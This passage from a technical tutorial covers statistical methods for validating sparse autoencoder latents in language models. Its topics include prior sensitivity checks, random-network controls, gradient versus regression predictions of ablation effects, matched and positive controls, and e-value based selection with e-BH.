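The same circularity would affect an analyst who asked a language model to rate descriptions of latents. "Praises the acting" would get a high rating for film reviews, so a list full of sensible descriptions would partly reflect the ratings. A latent that tracks an unexpected cue, such as directors' names, would get a low rating, even though finding cues nobody thought of is a main reason for using sparse autoencoders. The ratings must also come from a source that had no access to the outcomes. Skinner and colleagues used unpublished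 medical records for this reason, but a language model's training data may well include a public set of labelled reviews.

### A sensitivity check

An analyst can measure how much a selection depends on the prior by repeating the analysis with several reasonable ones:

1. Write down a low, a middle and a high guess for the number of real latents, and do the same for the slab width, before looking at any results.
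2. For each prior, simulate the number of active latents it implies, and discard any prior whose numbers are absurd.
3. Run the analysis with every remaining combination, using the same reviews and the same selection rule.
4. Repeat each run on shuffled verdicts and count the latents selected, all of which are false.
5. Report each selected latent's inclusion probability under the middle prior and its range over all the priors.

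If the analysis learns *w*, the guesses set the mean of the prior on *w*. For the horseshoe, they set the global scale through Piironen and Vehtari's rule. If the prior uses ratings from a language model, the analyst should add a run without ratings and several with reworded prompts. Skinner and colleagues tried 25 sets of ratings from five prompts on one group of patients. With 24 of the 25 sets, the spike-and-slab prior that used the ratings predicted better than the ordinary one.

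It also helps to report each latent's *tipping point*, the prior expected number of real latents at which that latent's posterior probability is exactly 0.5. For uncorrelated latents and a fixed *w*, it is *m*/(1 + Bayes factor). When latents are correlated, the analyst must find it by rerunning the model with different priors.

The table shows the results for three uncorrelated latents in a pool of 32,768. The guesses for the number of real latents are 10, 50 and 250, and *n*τ² is 9, 99 or 999. The tipping points use the middle slab, where *n*τ² is 99.

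| *z* | Probability under the middle prior | Range over nine priors | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30% | 3% to 77% | 119 real latents |
| 5 | 97% | 72% to 99.5% | 1.4 |
| 6 | 99.99% | 99.8% to over 99.99% | 0.006 |

The latents with a *z* of 5 and 6 pass a cut-off of 0.5 under all nine priors. The first latent passes only if the analyst expects at least 119 real latents, or somewhat fewer with a narrower slab. Its p-value of 0.00006 would be very strong evidence in a single test, but an analyst who expects 50 real latents should leave it off the list.

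## Running the same analysis on a randomised model

An analyst can check a search by running it on something that can't contain what they are looking for. In a well-known example from brain imaging, *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person was feeling.

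The scanner recorded 140 images in under six minutes, during which photographs alternated with rest. Bennett and colleagues tested whether the signal in each of 8,064 voxels (the small blocks that make up a scan) was stronger during the photographs. At an uncorrected threshold of *p* < 0.001, 16 voxels passed, several of them in a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. When they controlled either the false discovery rate or the family-wise error rate, no voxels passed, even at a level of 0.25.

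About eight voxels should pass by luck, since 8,064 × 0.001 ≈ 8. If the voxels were independent, the probability that 16 or more would pass would be less than 1%. But Bennett and colleagues had smoothed the images, as is usual, so neighbouring voxels shared much of their noise and tended to pass together. They also did not adjust for the correlation between successive images. Ignoring this correlation can make standard errors too small, just as treating tokens as independent observations can.

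Bennett and colleagues also checked how often other researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Of 490 brain-imaging studies published in five journals, 347 (71%) did. At one conference poster session, only nine of 42 did.

### Sentiment in a network that has learned nothing

For a neural network, the equivalent of the dead salmon is a network of the same design with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that activations in a random version of BERT, an older language model from Google, correlated with the sentiment of film reviews. The correlations involved the principal components of each layer, the directions along which its activations vary most.

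A correction for the number of tests should remove these correlations, but no such correction can remove the success of the *probe*, the simple classifier trained to predict sentiment from the same activations. The probe succeeds because the random activations do contain information about sentiment.

The activations of a random network carry information about the input because the network still treats different words differently. Each token has its own *embedding*, the list of numbers that enters the first layer. In a random network these numbers are random, but they are the same every time the token appears. The later layers mix the numbers without erasing the differences between words. A probe can therefore learn from the labels that the activations typical of "awful" go with negative reviews, even though the network has learned nothing about sentiment.

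Suppose "awful" appears in 40 of 500 negative reviews and 4 of 500 positive ones, and a latent of the random network is active on exactly those 44 reviews. A permutation test that shuffles the labels gives a p-value of about one in 100 million, which easily passes a Bonferroni correction for 32,768 latents. The p-value is correct, since the latent is associated with sentiment. But shuffling the labels breaks every link between the text and its sentiment, including those that come from the words alone. Passing this test therefore doesn't show that the network has learned a mechanism for judging sentiment.

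### A test against random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes comparing the trained network with many random ones:

1. Choose a number that measures how well an explanation fits, such as a probe's accuracy on held-out sentences.
2. Run the whole analysis on the trained network and record this number.
3. Randomise the network's weights, run the whole analysis again and record the new number. Repeat this for *B* random networks.
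4. Calculate the p-value with the formula for permutation tests, (*b* + 1)/(*B* + 1), where *b* is the number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one.

The smallest possible p-value is 0.048 with 20 random networks and 0.0099 with 100. The third step must include every choice the analyst made. If they picked the best layer of the trained network, for instance, they must also pick the best layer of each random one.

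The paper applies the test to three probes, using 100 random networks for each.

| What the probe predicts | Network | Compared with simple guessing | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of 1,000 sentences | BERT | Every layer much better | No layer significantly better |
| Parts of speech in 500 sentences | BERT | Better, especially in the middle layers | Only the middle layers better |
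| Latitude and longitude of named places | Pythia-160M | Much better, even from the embeddings alone | Final layers better |

For sentiment, a p-value above 0.05 means that at least five of the 100 random networks did as well as the trained BERT. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. Its advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers, and each probe had about 900 training sentences for 768 dimensions, so errors in fitting the probes could have hidden a real difference. The task may also be too easy, because single words reveal so much about a sentence's sentiment. A better task would require an answer that a linear probe can't get from the individual tokens.

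The random networks in the third experiment kept their trained embeddings. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variance in the places' coordinates, and the probe could still recover about 38% after all the random layers. The final layers of the trained network scored about 25 standard deviations above the random ones, but random networks vary little among themselves, so even a modest improvement can be many standard deviations.

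Dead-salmon results can remain even if the control randomises all the weights, although the paper claims they can't. A test at the 0.05 level still gives a significant result on a random network up to 5% of the time, and an analyst who tests 12 layers separately has to correct for 12 tests.

A latent in one network has no counterpart in another, so the analyst can't compare a latent with the same-numbered latent in a random network. Even if the latents could be matched, a Bonferroni correction would require as many random networks as shuffles, at least 655,359. Comparing a summary of the whole search, such as the number of latents selected, is more practical. If the search selects 44 latents in the trained network and between 30 and 50 in each of 20 random ones, the count of 44 is no evidence of learning.

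The analyst must also decide which verdict to use. A random network still computes log-probabilities for "positive" and "negative" from its own activations, so some of its latents will have a real effect on its verdict, even though that verdict is meaningless. To test whether the latents reflect something learned about reviews, the analyst should use the same outcome for every network, either the human labels or the trained model's verdicts.

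### Choosing what to randomise

Randomising all the weights is only one possible control. Each control preserves something different, which determines what the analyst can conclude if the real network scores higher.

| Control | What it preserves | What a higher score for the real network suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the labels | The network and its activations | The activations carry information about the outcome |
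| Randomise all the weights | The network's design and the texts | The result depends on something the network learned |
| Randomise all but the embeddings | What the embeddings learned | The layers add something to the embeddings |
| Reset some layers | What the other layers learned | The result depends on what the reset layers learned |
| Rotate the activations at random | The distances and angles between activations | The result depends on particular neurons or directions |
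| Use a partly trained version | What the network had learned by then | The result depends on later training |

A random rotation mixes all the neurons in a layer while preserving the information in them, so it is a useful control for claims about individual neurons. It is useless for a probe with a ridge penalty, which has the same accuracy on the raw activations before and after any rotation. For latents, the analyst should apply the existing autoencoder to the rotated activations, because a newly trained one would probably learn rotated versions of the same latents.

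Another reason resetting some layers can mislead is that the layers after them receive activations unlike any they received in training. A score may then fall because the reset disrupted the whole network. The analyst can avoid this by measuring the score at the output of the reset layers.

### Sparse autoencoders trained on random transformers

Random networks also produce latents that look meaningful. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. For comparison, they trained autoencoders on three random versions of each model:

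- one with every weight matrix redrawn from a Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix
- one that did the same but kept the trained embeddings
- the model as it was before any training.

They also included a stricter control, which used the trained model but gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared. This removes the consistency that lets a random network tell words apart.

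The autoencoders had 64 latents per dimension, as in the running example, with 32 active on each token. Heap and colleagues drew 100 latents from each autoencoder and had a language model describe each one from the texts that activated it most. The language model then used the description to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activated the latent. A latent's score was the area under the curve for these judgements, where 0.5 is chance.

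For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control with inconsistent embeddings scored close to chance. In many settings, the autoencoders also reconstructed the activations about equally well for the trained and random versions. Training some of the autoencoders on ten times as much text gave similar results, as did changing the number of latents.

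One measure, *entropy*, did distinguish the trained models from the random ones. Heap and colleagues used it to measure how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. A latent that is active on only one token has an entropy of zero, and one that is equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of three bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models. It was generally lower in the random models and did not rise in the same way, because most of their latents were active on one or a few tokens.

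One latent from a random model, for example, was active on the token "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The language model described it as detecting nouns for people or entities with authority over something, so a description can make a latent seem more abstract than it is. By contrast, a latent from the trained model was active on "Development" and "Authority" in texts about economic development.

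Heap and colleagues suggest a reason why autoencoders find sparse latents in random networks. Suppose an embedding is **x** = **Dz**, where **z** is a list of mostly zero values and the columns of **D** are directions. After multiplication by a random matrix **W**, the result is

**Wx** = (**WD**)**z**.

The directions have changed, but **z** is the same and just as sparse, so an autoencoder may still recover it. Real layers aren't purely linear, and in small simulations random nonlinear layers made even unstructured inputs look sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open whether random transformers mainly preserve sparse structure or create it.

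They don't claim that latents from trained models are meaningless. In the largest model, only the trained version had latents that combined high entropy with a high score. An analyst who compares only average scores would miss this difference.

The overlap seems to depend on the setting. Heap and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which description scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer transformers. In their own experiments, random versions of the smaller Pythia models also scored relatively low. They also cite a study of chess in which autoencoders found considerably more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. Their explanation is that a word may already stand for a concept, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, doesn't correspond to a single rare input.

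Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised part of the autoencoder instead and left the language model trained. This is a related control rather than a replication of Heap and colleagues' experiment. They report that the partly random autoencoders nearly matched ordinary ones:

| Measure | Partly random autoencoder | Ordinary autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
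| Accuracy of latents' descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting a concept from one latent | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The most successful version wasn't very random, which makes the match less striking. It let each latent's direction move during training as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at or above 0.8. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a direction can stay within this limit and still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any target. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62.

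Concept prediction barely got worse, however. At one setting, the fixed random directions scored 0.70, the same as the ordinary autoencoder. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such results partly to the number of latents, because among tens of thousands some will match a concept by chance. Held-out data won't expose these matches, because the chance lies in which directions the autoencoder has. A direction that happens to separate positive from negative reviews will also separate new ones.

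Repeating a latent search on random models takes a lot of compute, because each model needs its own autoencoder. Korznikov and colleagues' autoencoders each took about 12 hours to train on one graphics processor. At that rate, 20 random models would take 240 hours, and the smallest possible p-value with 20 models is 0.048.

### Several explanations that fit equally well

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls removing dead-salmon results a low bar. An explanation that passes fits the trained network better than a random network, but several incompatible explanations may pass equally well.

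In the paper's small example, a network has an input *X*, which is 0 or 1, and two internal units, *A* and *B*, which both copy *X*. The output is 1 if either unit is 1, so it always equals *X*. An analyst looks for a circuit by setting the units outside it to zero and checking whether the output changes. The output is always correct whether the analyst keeps only *A*, only *B*, or both.

More data can't settle which circuit is right, so this problem differs from sampling variation in circuits found from limited data. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't help either, because *A* alone and *B* alone are equally small. Comparing the circuits with random networks gives all three the same p-value, since they fit equally well. An analyst who ablated one unit at a time would conclude that neither matters, because each compensates for the loss of the other.

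Setting a unit to 1 when the input is 0 does separate the circuits:

| | Output when *A* is set to 1 | Output when *B* is set to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The real network | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with only *A* | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with only *B* | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with both | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both units matches the network. The solution was easy to find here because the analyst knew about both pathways. In a large network, backup pathways may operate only on some inputs, and the paper treats finding the right interventions as an open problem.

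The paper argues more broadly that this kind of ambiguity is the main cause of unreliable explanations. The example proves that the ambiguity can occur, but not that it is common in trained networks. The random BERT isn't evidence for the broader claim either, since the paper attributes that result to uncorrected tests and to confusing what a probe can decode with what the network computes. The paper's practical advice, which doesn't depend on this claim, is to report all the explanations that the evidence can't separate. In this example, that means reporting that either pathway is sufficient.

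## Testing selected features by intervention

An analyst can test each selected latent by altering it and checking whether the verdict changes. This takes many runs of the model, but Guo and colleagues prove that the activations already recorded can't, in general, predict the result.

### Why activations don't determine an intervention's effect

Suppose the analyst has recorded the activations **x**₁ and **x**₂ on two prompts, along with the model's output on each. Let *F* be the function that the later layers compute from the activations, and let **v** be a direction perpendicular to **x**₁ − **x**₂. Now imagine another model whose later layers compute

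*G*(**x**) = *F*(**x**) + *t* × **v**·(**x** − **x**₁),

where *t* is any number. The added term is zero on both prompts, so the two models give identical outputs and no statistic based on the recorded data can tell them apart. But steering by an amount ε along **v** changes the output of *G* by ε*t* more than it changes the output of *F*. Since *t* can be any number, the data are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign.

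Adding prompts helps only slowly. The differences between *n* prompts span at most *n* − 1 dimensions, and the argument applies to any average edit that isn't entirely within that span. Guo and colleagues count the activations at every token after the first, so a 200-token review in Pythia-70M has 199 × 512 = 101,888 dimensions, more than a few thousand reviews can span. In their data, they compared at most eleven prompts at a time, and over 99.9% of the length of a typical steering edit lay outside the span.

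The proof assumes that the later layers could have computed *G* instead of *F*. An analyst who has the model's weights knows that those layers compute *F* and can run the intervention or approximate its effect. The result therefore limits what anyone can infer from recordings alone.

### Three reasons a regression misjudges an intervention

The approximation uses the *gradient*, the slope of the output with respect to each activation. Multiplying the edit by the gradient and averaging over prompts predicts the intervention's effect, provided the edit is small. One backward pass per prompt is enough for all latents, whereas ablating each of 32,768 latents separately on 1,000 reviews would take about 33 million runs.

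Guo and colleagues compare this with a regression of the output on a latent's activity. The regression's prediction is its slope multiplied by the average change in activity that the intervention makes. They show that the regression's prediction minus the gradient's is exactly

curvature term + omitted-variable term − covariance of edit and gradient.

They give a small example of each.

| Source of the gap | Activations | Output | Edit | Regression | Gradient |
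|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature | *x* is −1 or 1 | *x*³ | Add 1 to *x* | 1 | 3 |
| Omitted variable | *x*₁ and *x*₂ are always equal | *x*₂ | Add 1 to *x*₁ | 1 | 0 |
| Covariance | *x* is 0 or 2 | *x*²/4 | Set *x* to 0 | −½ | −1 |

In the curvature example, a straight line through the two observed points has a slope of 1, but the curve's slope at both points is 3. The omitted-variable example, which Guo and colleagues write as *H* = (*X*, *X*), is the most relevant to latents. The regression on *x*₁ fits perfectly because *x*₁ always equals *x*₂, yet changing *x*₁ alone has no effect. In the covariance example, ablation makes a large edit where the output is most sensitive and no edit where it is insensitive, so multiplying the average edit by the average sensitivity misses part of the predicted effect.

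The covariance example also shows a weakness of the gradient. Setting *x* to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0 on half the prompts and changes nothing on the rest, so the average effect is −½. The regression happens to give this value. The gradient is wrong by a factor of two because the edit is large and the output is curved, so the effect of a large edit can only be established by making the edit and measuring the result.

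### Gradient predictions against real interventions

Guo and colleagues used 7,063 prompts to choose latents and 1,755 others to test the predictions. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted the sign of the effect, counting only single-latent ablations that had one.

| Model | Gradient | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% |
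| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% |

The regression scored worse than a coin toss because a prediction of zero counted as a miss. It used only each latent's activity at the final token, where many latents were never active. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, its prediction was zero or negligible for 29% to 37% of the selected latents even though the gradient predicted an effect. Regressions on activity averaged over tokens avoided most of these zero or negligible predictions but still overstated the effects overall.

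Steering gave a similar result for small edits. Among latents with the largest regression coefficients, the median ratio of the real effect to the gradient's prediction was between 1.000 and 1.001, and the two always had the same sign. The coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times the real effect, and 21% to 50% of them had the wrong sign.

The gradient's prediction becomes less accurate as the steering gets stronger. When Guo and colleagues added an amount equal to a latent's highest observed activity, the prediction was off by more than half its own size for 4% to 24% of the latents their importance tests selected. At five times that amount, it was off by that much for 65% to 74% of them. An analyst who plans to steer strongly should therefore measure the effect at the intended strength.

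A latent's activity can also poorly predict whether it is useful for steering. Guo and colleagues cite Arad, Mueller and Belinkov's *SAEs Are Good for Steering If You Select the Right Features* (2025) among studies finding that evidence from a latent's activations rarely coincides with evidence from its effect on the output. For steering, it makes sense to rank latents by their estimated effect on the output and use activations mainly to describe them.

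Guo and colleagues tested a ranking of this kind by choosing up to ten latents per task on some prompts and ablating the set on others. Sets chosen by gradient had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or regression coefficients in every combination of model and task. They also had larger effects than sets chosen by the importance tests in three of the four models. Guo and colleagues planned the comparison after they knew the main results. It measures only the size of the effect, so a latent whose removal damages every prediction would score well even if it had nothing to do with the concept the analyst cares about.

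### Matched controls for enriched latents

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tests whether a latent's effect is specific to its concept. The study trained autoencoders on two layers of each of two Pythia models and labelled each latent with the next token whose frequency rose most, relative to its usual frequency, when the latent was active. A latent counted as enriched if that frequency rose more than fourfold.

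This threshold rejected all 16 null features in the study, including random directions and latents that were almost never active. But none of them had an enrichment above 1.2, so they were easy to reject.

The study then took the 150 most enriched latents from each layer and removed each one's contribution on held-out text. A latent passed if removing it harmed predictions of its own token more than predictions elsewhere, by more than 1.96 standard errors. Of the 600 latents, 191 had tokens that were too rare in the held-out text. For 118 of these, the token was the "send" in "Townsend", a name that appeared in only one article. Another four had no suitable controls, which left 405 to test.

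Removing any active latent may change some predictions, so the study compared each selected latent with up to three *matched controls*. These were latents from the same layer that were active about as often and as strongly, but were enriched for other tokens. The study removed each control and measured the effect on the selected latent's token.

Of the 405 enriched latents, 183 (45%) passed the ablation test, compared with two of the 405 sets of controls (0.5%). General disruption therefore can't explain most of the passes. The number of tests can't explain them either, since about ten of 405 null latents would pass a one-sided threshold of 1.96 by chance. Enrichment is useful evidence of a specific effect, but more than half of the enriched latents did not pass.

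The researchers set a plan before their first run, then changed the definition of a concept, the ablation and the matching after seeing the results. In the first run, 46% of the latents and 7% of the controls were supported, so the changes mostly affected the controls. Counting latents with rare tokens as failures would lower the final share of supported latents from 45% to 31%.

### Positive controls and what a failed test means

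A latent can fail the test because it has no specific effect or because the test can't detect the effect. A *positive control*, an intervention that should pass, helps distinguish these cases. As its positive control, *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* computed and ablated, for each concept, the direction in the activations that most increases the score of the concept's token.

| Model and layer | Enriched latents that passed | Positive controls that passed | Positive controls with the wrong sign |
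|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 24% | 79% | 0% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 54% | 100% | 0% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 42% | 7% | 93% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 58% | 55% | 19% |

At layer 8 of the larger model, ablating the direction usually harmed predictions of the concept less than predictions elsewhere. The control had failed there, so it couldn't be used to measure the test's sensitivity. In the smaller model, the test detected 90% of the positive controls and supported 40% of the enriched latents.

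Dividing 40% by 90% suggests that about 44% of the latents in the smaller model have a specific effect. This estimate is probably too low, because the positive controls were directions chosen for their strong influence on the token, and the test will detect weaker effects less often. A better positive control would have an effect about as large as the smallest one the analyst wants to detect.

The study also tried the opposite intervention, activating each latent where it was normally inactive and checking whether this helped the model predict the latent's token. This test supported 65% of the latents, including 100 of the 222 that had failed under ablation. In total, 70% of the latents passed at least one of the two tests. That figure may be too high, because each latent had two chances to pass and the second test had no matched controls. Still, many of the latents that failed under ablation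 may have an effect that ablation doesn't reveal.

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) recommends describing a failed test only as "not established". The failure applies to one intervention, at one place in the network and one strength, measured on one output. The analyst can make a stronger statement by reporting the smallest effect the test would have reliably detected.

### Controls that go through the same search

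Random directions are a common control for steering and ablation, but Eftekharizadeh shows that they can be too weak. The experiments used multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. To find out whether a model's later explanation of its answer drew on the hint, Eftekharizadeh fitted a direction in the activations that tracked which option the hint named.

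In one model, intervening along this direction had a clearly larger effect than intervening along a random direction with similar geometry, in all three repetitions. Eftekharizadeh then scrambled the hint labels and fitted another direction by the same procedure. Although the scrambled labels carried no information about the hint, this new direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. Most of the effect therefore came from whatever the fitting procedure tends to pick out regardless of the labels.

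An analyst can build the same kind of control for latents by repeating the whole search with shuffled verdicts and ablating the latents that the shuffled search selects. If the search favours strongly active latents, for instance, the control latents will be strongly active too. The analyst should also measure how much each intervention changes the activations, since Eftekharizadeh found that directions of equal length can produce changes of different sizes.

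Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, combined matched controls with held-out data. The candidates were the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, which move information between tokens. Each prompt listed four words and then repeated the first three, and the model had to predict the fourth. Huang ranked the heads by how much ablating each one lowered the log-probability of the correct word on 100 examples, then tested the top five on another 100.

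On the held-out examples, ablating one of the five selected heads lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average, which cuts the probability by about a third. The average drop was 0.029 for random sets of five heads and 0.051 for sets from the same layers. None of 1,000 control sets of either kind had as large an average drop as the selected five, so both p-values were 0.001.

The evidence that these heads are specific to copying is much weaker. Huang subtracted each head's effect on arithmetic problems from its effect on copying. The difference averaged 0.139 for the selected heads and 0.011 for random ones, with a p-value of 0.078. In a larger repeat that Huang had committed to in advance, the p-value was 0.274. An analyst who had tested only copying might have called these copying heads, even though removing them may disrupt the model in general.

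Huang also found an error in an existing program for ablating heads. The program set part of the attention block's output to zero after the block had mixed the heads together, so it didn't remove any single head. The effects it measured had a correlation of only 0.06 with the correct ones, and the two lists of the top five heads shared no heads. Statistical correction would not have revealed this mistake. Huang's corrected code includes tests to check that an ablation sets only the intended head's values to zero.

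### E-values and early stopping

Each intervention requires running the model, so analysts like to check results as they arrive and stop once they are clear. Stopping this way makes ordinary p-values invalid. If the null hypothesis is true and the analyst checks the p-value after every 100 reviews, stopping as soon as it falls below 0.05, the chance of a false positive within ten checks is about 19%.

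E-values, which served earlier to combine knockoff runs, do allow early stopping. One way to build an e-value is to place a series of bets against the null hypothesis. Suppose the analyst ablates a latent on each held-out review, separately ablates a matched control, and records a win if the latent's ablation shifts the verdict more. The null hypothesis is that the latent wins with a probability of at most one half on each review, whatever happened on the earlier ones. The analyst then

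1. starts with *E* = 1
2. multiplies *E* by 1.5 after each win and by 0.5 after each loss
3. stops at any time and reports *E*.

If wins and losses are equally likely, the average multiplier is 1, so *E* does not grow on average. If the latent wins nine of the first ten reviews, *E* is 1.5⁹ × 0.5 = 19.2. Another win raises it to 28.8.

The running value of *E* is called an *e-process*. Under the null hypothesis, no stopping rule can raise its expectation above one, just as no rule for leaving a casino makes a fair game profitable on average. Suppose the analyst stops as soon as *E* reaches 20. If the probability of this were above 1/20, the expectation of *E* would exceed 20 × 1/20 = 1. The chance of ever reaching 20 is therefore at most 5%, however often the analyst checks, a result known as *Ville's inequality*.

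The size of the bet affects power but not validity. The general multiplier is 1 + λ(*B* − ½), where *B* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the example used λ = 1. If a latent wins 60% of the time, bets this large shrink *E* towards zero in the long run. With λ = 0.4, *E* typically grows by about 2% per review. The analyst can adjust λ using the earlier reviews, but must set it before seeing the result of the next one.

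### Selecting latents with e-BH

The *e-BH* procedure, also used to combine the knockoff runs, adapts Benjamini-Hochberg to e-values. With *m* candidates and a target FDR of *q*, it finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th largest e-value is at least *m*/(*qk*) and selects the top *k* latents.

For ten candidates and *q* = 0.1, the thresholds are 100/*k*. Suppose the five largest e-values are as follows and the rest are below 5.

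| Rank | E-value | Threshold | Meets it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 100 | Yes |
| 2 | 60 | 50 | Yes |
| 3 | 30 | 33.3 | No |
| 4 | 28 | 25 | Yes |
| 5 | 6 | 20 | No |

The procedure selects four latents. As with BH, the third is included because the fourth meets its threshold.

This controls the FDR because each selected null latent adds 1/*k* to the share of false selections, and 1/*k* is at most *q*/*m* times that latent's e-value. The null latents' expected e-values add up to at most *m*, so the expected share of false selections is at most *q*.

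This argument holds however the e-values are related, so the procedure works for near-duplicate latents without the factor-of-11 correction that Benjamini-Yekutieli requires for 32,768 tests. The analyst can also monitor all the e-processes and stop when the list is good enough, provided the bets stay fair given everything seen so far. Independent reviews in random order make this condition reasonable.

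The e-BH threshold is high when the pool is large. If e-BH selects 40 of 32,768 latents at *q* = 0.1, each needs an e-value of at least 8,192. With well-chosen bets, a latent that wins 75% of the time would typically reach this threshold in about 70 reviews, and one that wins 60% of the time in about 450. Each review requires an ablation for every remaining candidate, so it is usually worth narrowing the pool first, using gradients on separate reviews.

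### Six latents where knockoffs found none

*Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (Khera, 2026) builds an e-process for each latent from paired ablations and applies e-BH. On an artificial task with known answers, the procedure made no false discoveries in ten repetitions at a target false discovery rate of 5%. It recovered real features in proportion to the size of their effects.

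Khera then tested 89 latents of GPT-2 small on a task in which the model must name the person who receives something. At a target false discovery rate of 5%, e-BH selected six latents, so each had an e-value of at least 89/(0.05 × 6) ≈ 297. Published interpretations of five of the six fit the structure of the task. Knockoffs based on a Gaussian model selected none on the same data.

Knockoff+ has a minimum selection size, which could explain the difference. At a target of 5%, it selects either no latents or at least 20. If only six latents stood out, the next 14 in order of |*W*| would all need a positive sign by chance, which has a probability of about one in 16,000. Knockoff+ would then almost always select nothing, even with perfect copies.

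This explanation holds only if Khera used knockoff+ at or near that target and few latents stood out. The version without the added 1 has no such minimum, so it could have selected six latents. If Khera used that version, poor copies or weak associations are more likely to explain its failure. The two methods also test different claims. Knockoffs test whether a latent carries information about the outcome that the other latents don't, whereas Khera's procedure tests whether ablating a latent changes the model's behaviour. A latent with a near-duplicate could fail either test, and a latent can also pass one and fail the other. The comparison therefore doesn't show that e-values are more powerful than knockoffs in general.

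### Estimating effects while the evaluation changes

An e-value measures the evidence that an effect exists, but not how large the effect is. To estimate its size, *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses *confidence sequences*, which are confidence intervals that remain valid however often the analyst checks them.

The simplest version requires scores between 0 and 1, such as the share of the model's normal behaviour that an intervention restores. It divides the permitted error δ among all possible sample sizes, giving δₙ = 6δ/(π²*n*²) to size *n*. These amounts add up to δ. The interval after *n* tests is the average score plus or minus

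√(ln(2/δₙ)/(2*n*)).

After 1,000 tests with δ = 0.05, the interval's half-width is 0.095, compared with 0.043 for an interval of the same kind whose sample size is fixed in advance. A more efficient version runs an e-process against each possible value of the average and keeps the values whose e-process has never reached 1/δ. In Asiaee's experiments, the more efficient sequences reduced the number of tests needed by a factor of 10 to 30.

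With either version, the analyst can stop once the whole interval lies above the smallest effect worth reporting, but must choose that threshold before testing starts. A confidence sequence remains valid if the analyst checks one score repeatedly, but not if they switch to a more favourable score halfway through.

Asiaee also allows the analyst to test interventions that look interesting more often. Suppose the claim is about the average effect of many ways of altering a circuit, and one alteration, which should make up 1% of the tests, seems to give unusual results. The analyst could draw half the tests from the original list and half from a new list on which this alteration makes up 50%. It would then make up 25.5% of all tests, and a plain average would give it far too much weight. Multiplying each of its scores by 0.01/0.255 ≈ 0.04 corrects this. Because half the tests still come from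 the original list, no weight can exceed 2, so a few rare results can't dominate the estimate.

The claim depends on the original list of tests. In one of Asiaee's examples, each test replaces a random selection of a circuit's internal values with those from another input. Replacing each value with a probability of 0.1 tests whether the circuit survives mild changes, while a probability of 0.5 makes the test much more demanding. Two studies using different probabilities could therefore report different results for the same circuit and both be correct.

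### When removing a real cause changes little

Ablation can miss a latent that the model uses if another latent supplies the same information, as when two units both copied the input in the earlier example. The gradient can also miss both latents. If the output is min(1, *x*₁ + *x*₂) and both activities are 1, a small change in either has no effect. More reviews won't help, and an e-process will never accumulate evidence for either latent.

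*Activation patching* works in the opposite direction. The analyst runs the model on an input that lacks the relevant information and sets one component to its value from a normal run. Asiaee scores the result as the share of the lost behaviour that returns. The two tests can give opposite results, depending on how the latents combine.

| Verdict requires | Remove one latent | Restore one latent |
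|---|---|---|
| Either latent | No change | Full recovery |
| Both latents | Full loss | No recovery |

An analyst who runs only one of these tests will miss real contributions in one of the two cases. If restoring a latent succeeds where ablating it fails, this suggests redundancy but doesn't prove it, because the difference could have other causes.

Removing both latents at once gives more direct evidence. If removing either one alone changes nothing but removing both reverses the verdict, the pair matters. Testing every pair among 44 selected latents takes 946 ablations per review, which is feasible, but a pool of 32,768 latents has about 537 million pairs, which is too many to test. The analyst can instead group latents with similar activity or directions and ablate each group. Larger groups disrupt the model more, so the matched controls must be groups of the same size and similar activity.

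Adding up the effects of individual latents can't predict the effect of the group. When Guo and colleagues ablated sets of latents in Gemma-2-9B, interactions between latents accounted for more than half of the gradient prediction's error. Interactions did not dominate the error in the other three models.

Even removing every relevant latent may leave the information in the activation. Guo and colleagues' interventions, like many others, keep the autoencoder's error term, the part of the activation that no latent reproduces. If the error term also carries a review's sentiment, the model may give the same verdict after all the sentiment latents are ablated. The analyst can check by removing the error term along with the sentiment latents and comparing the result with removing the error term alone.
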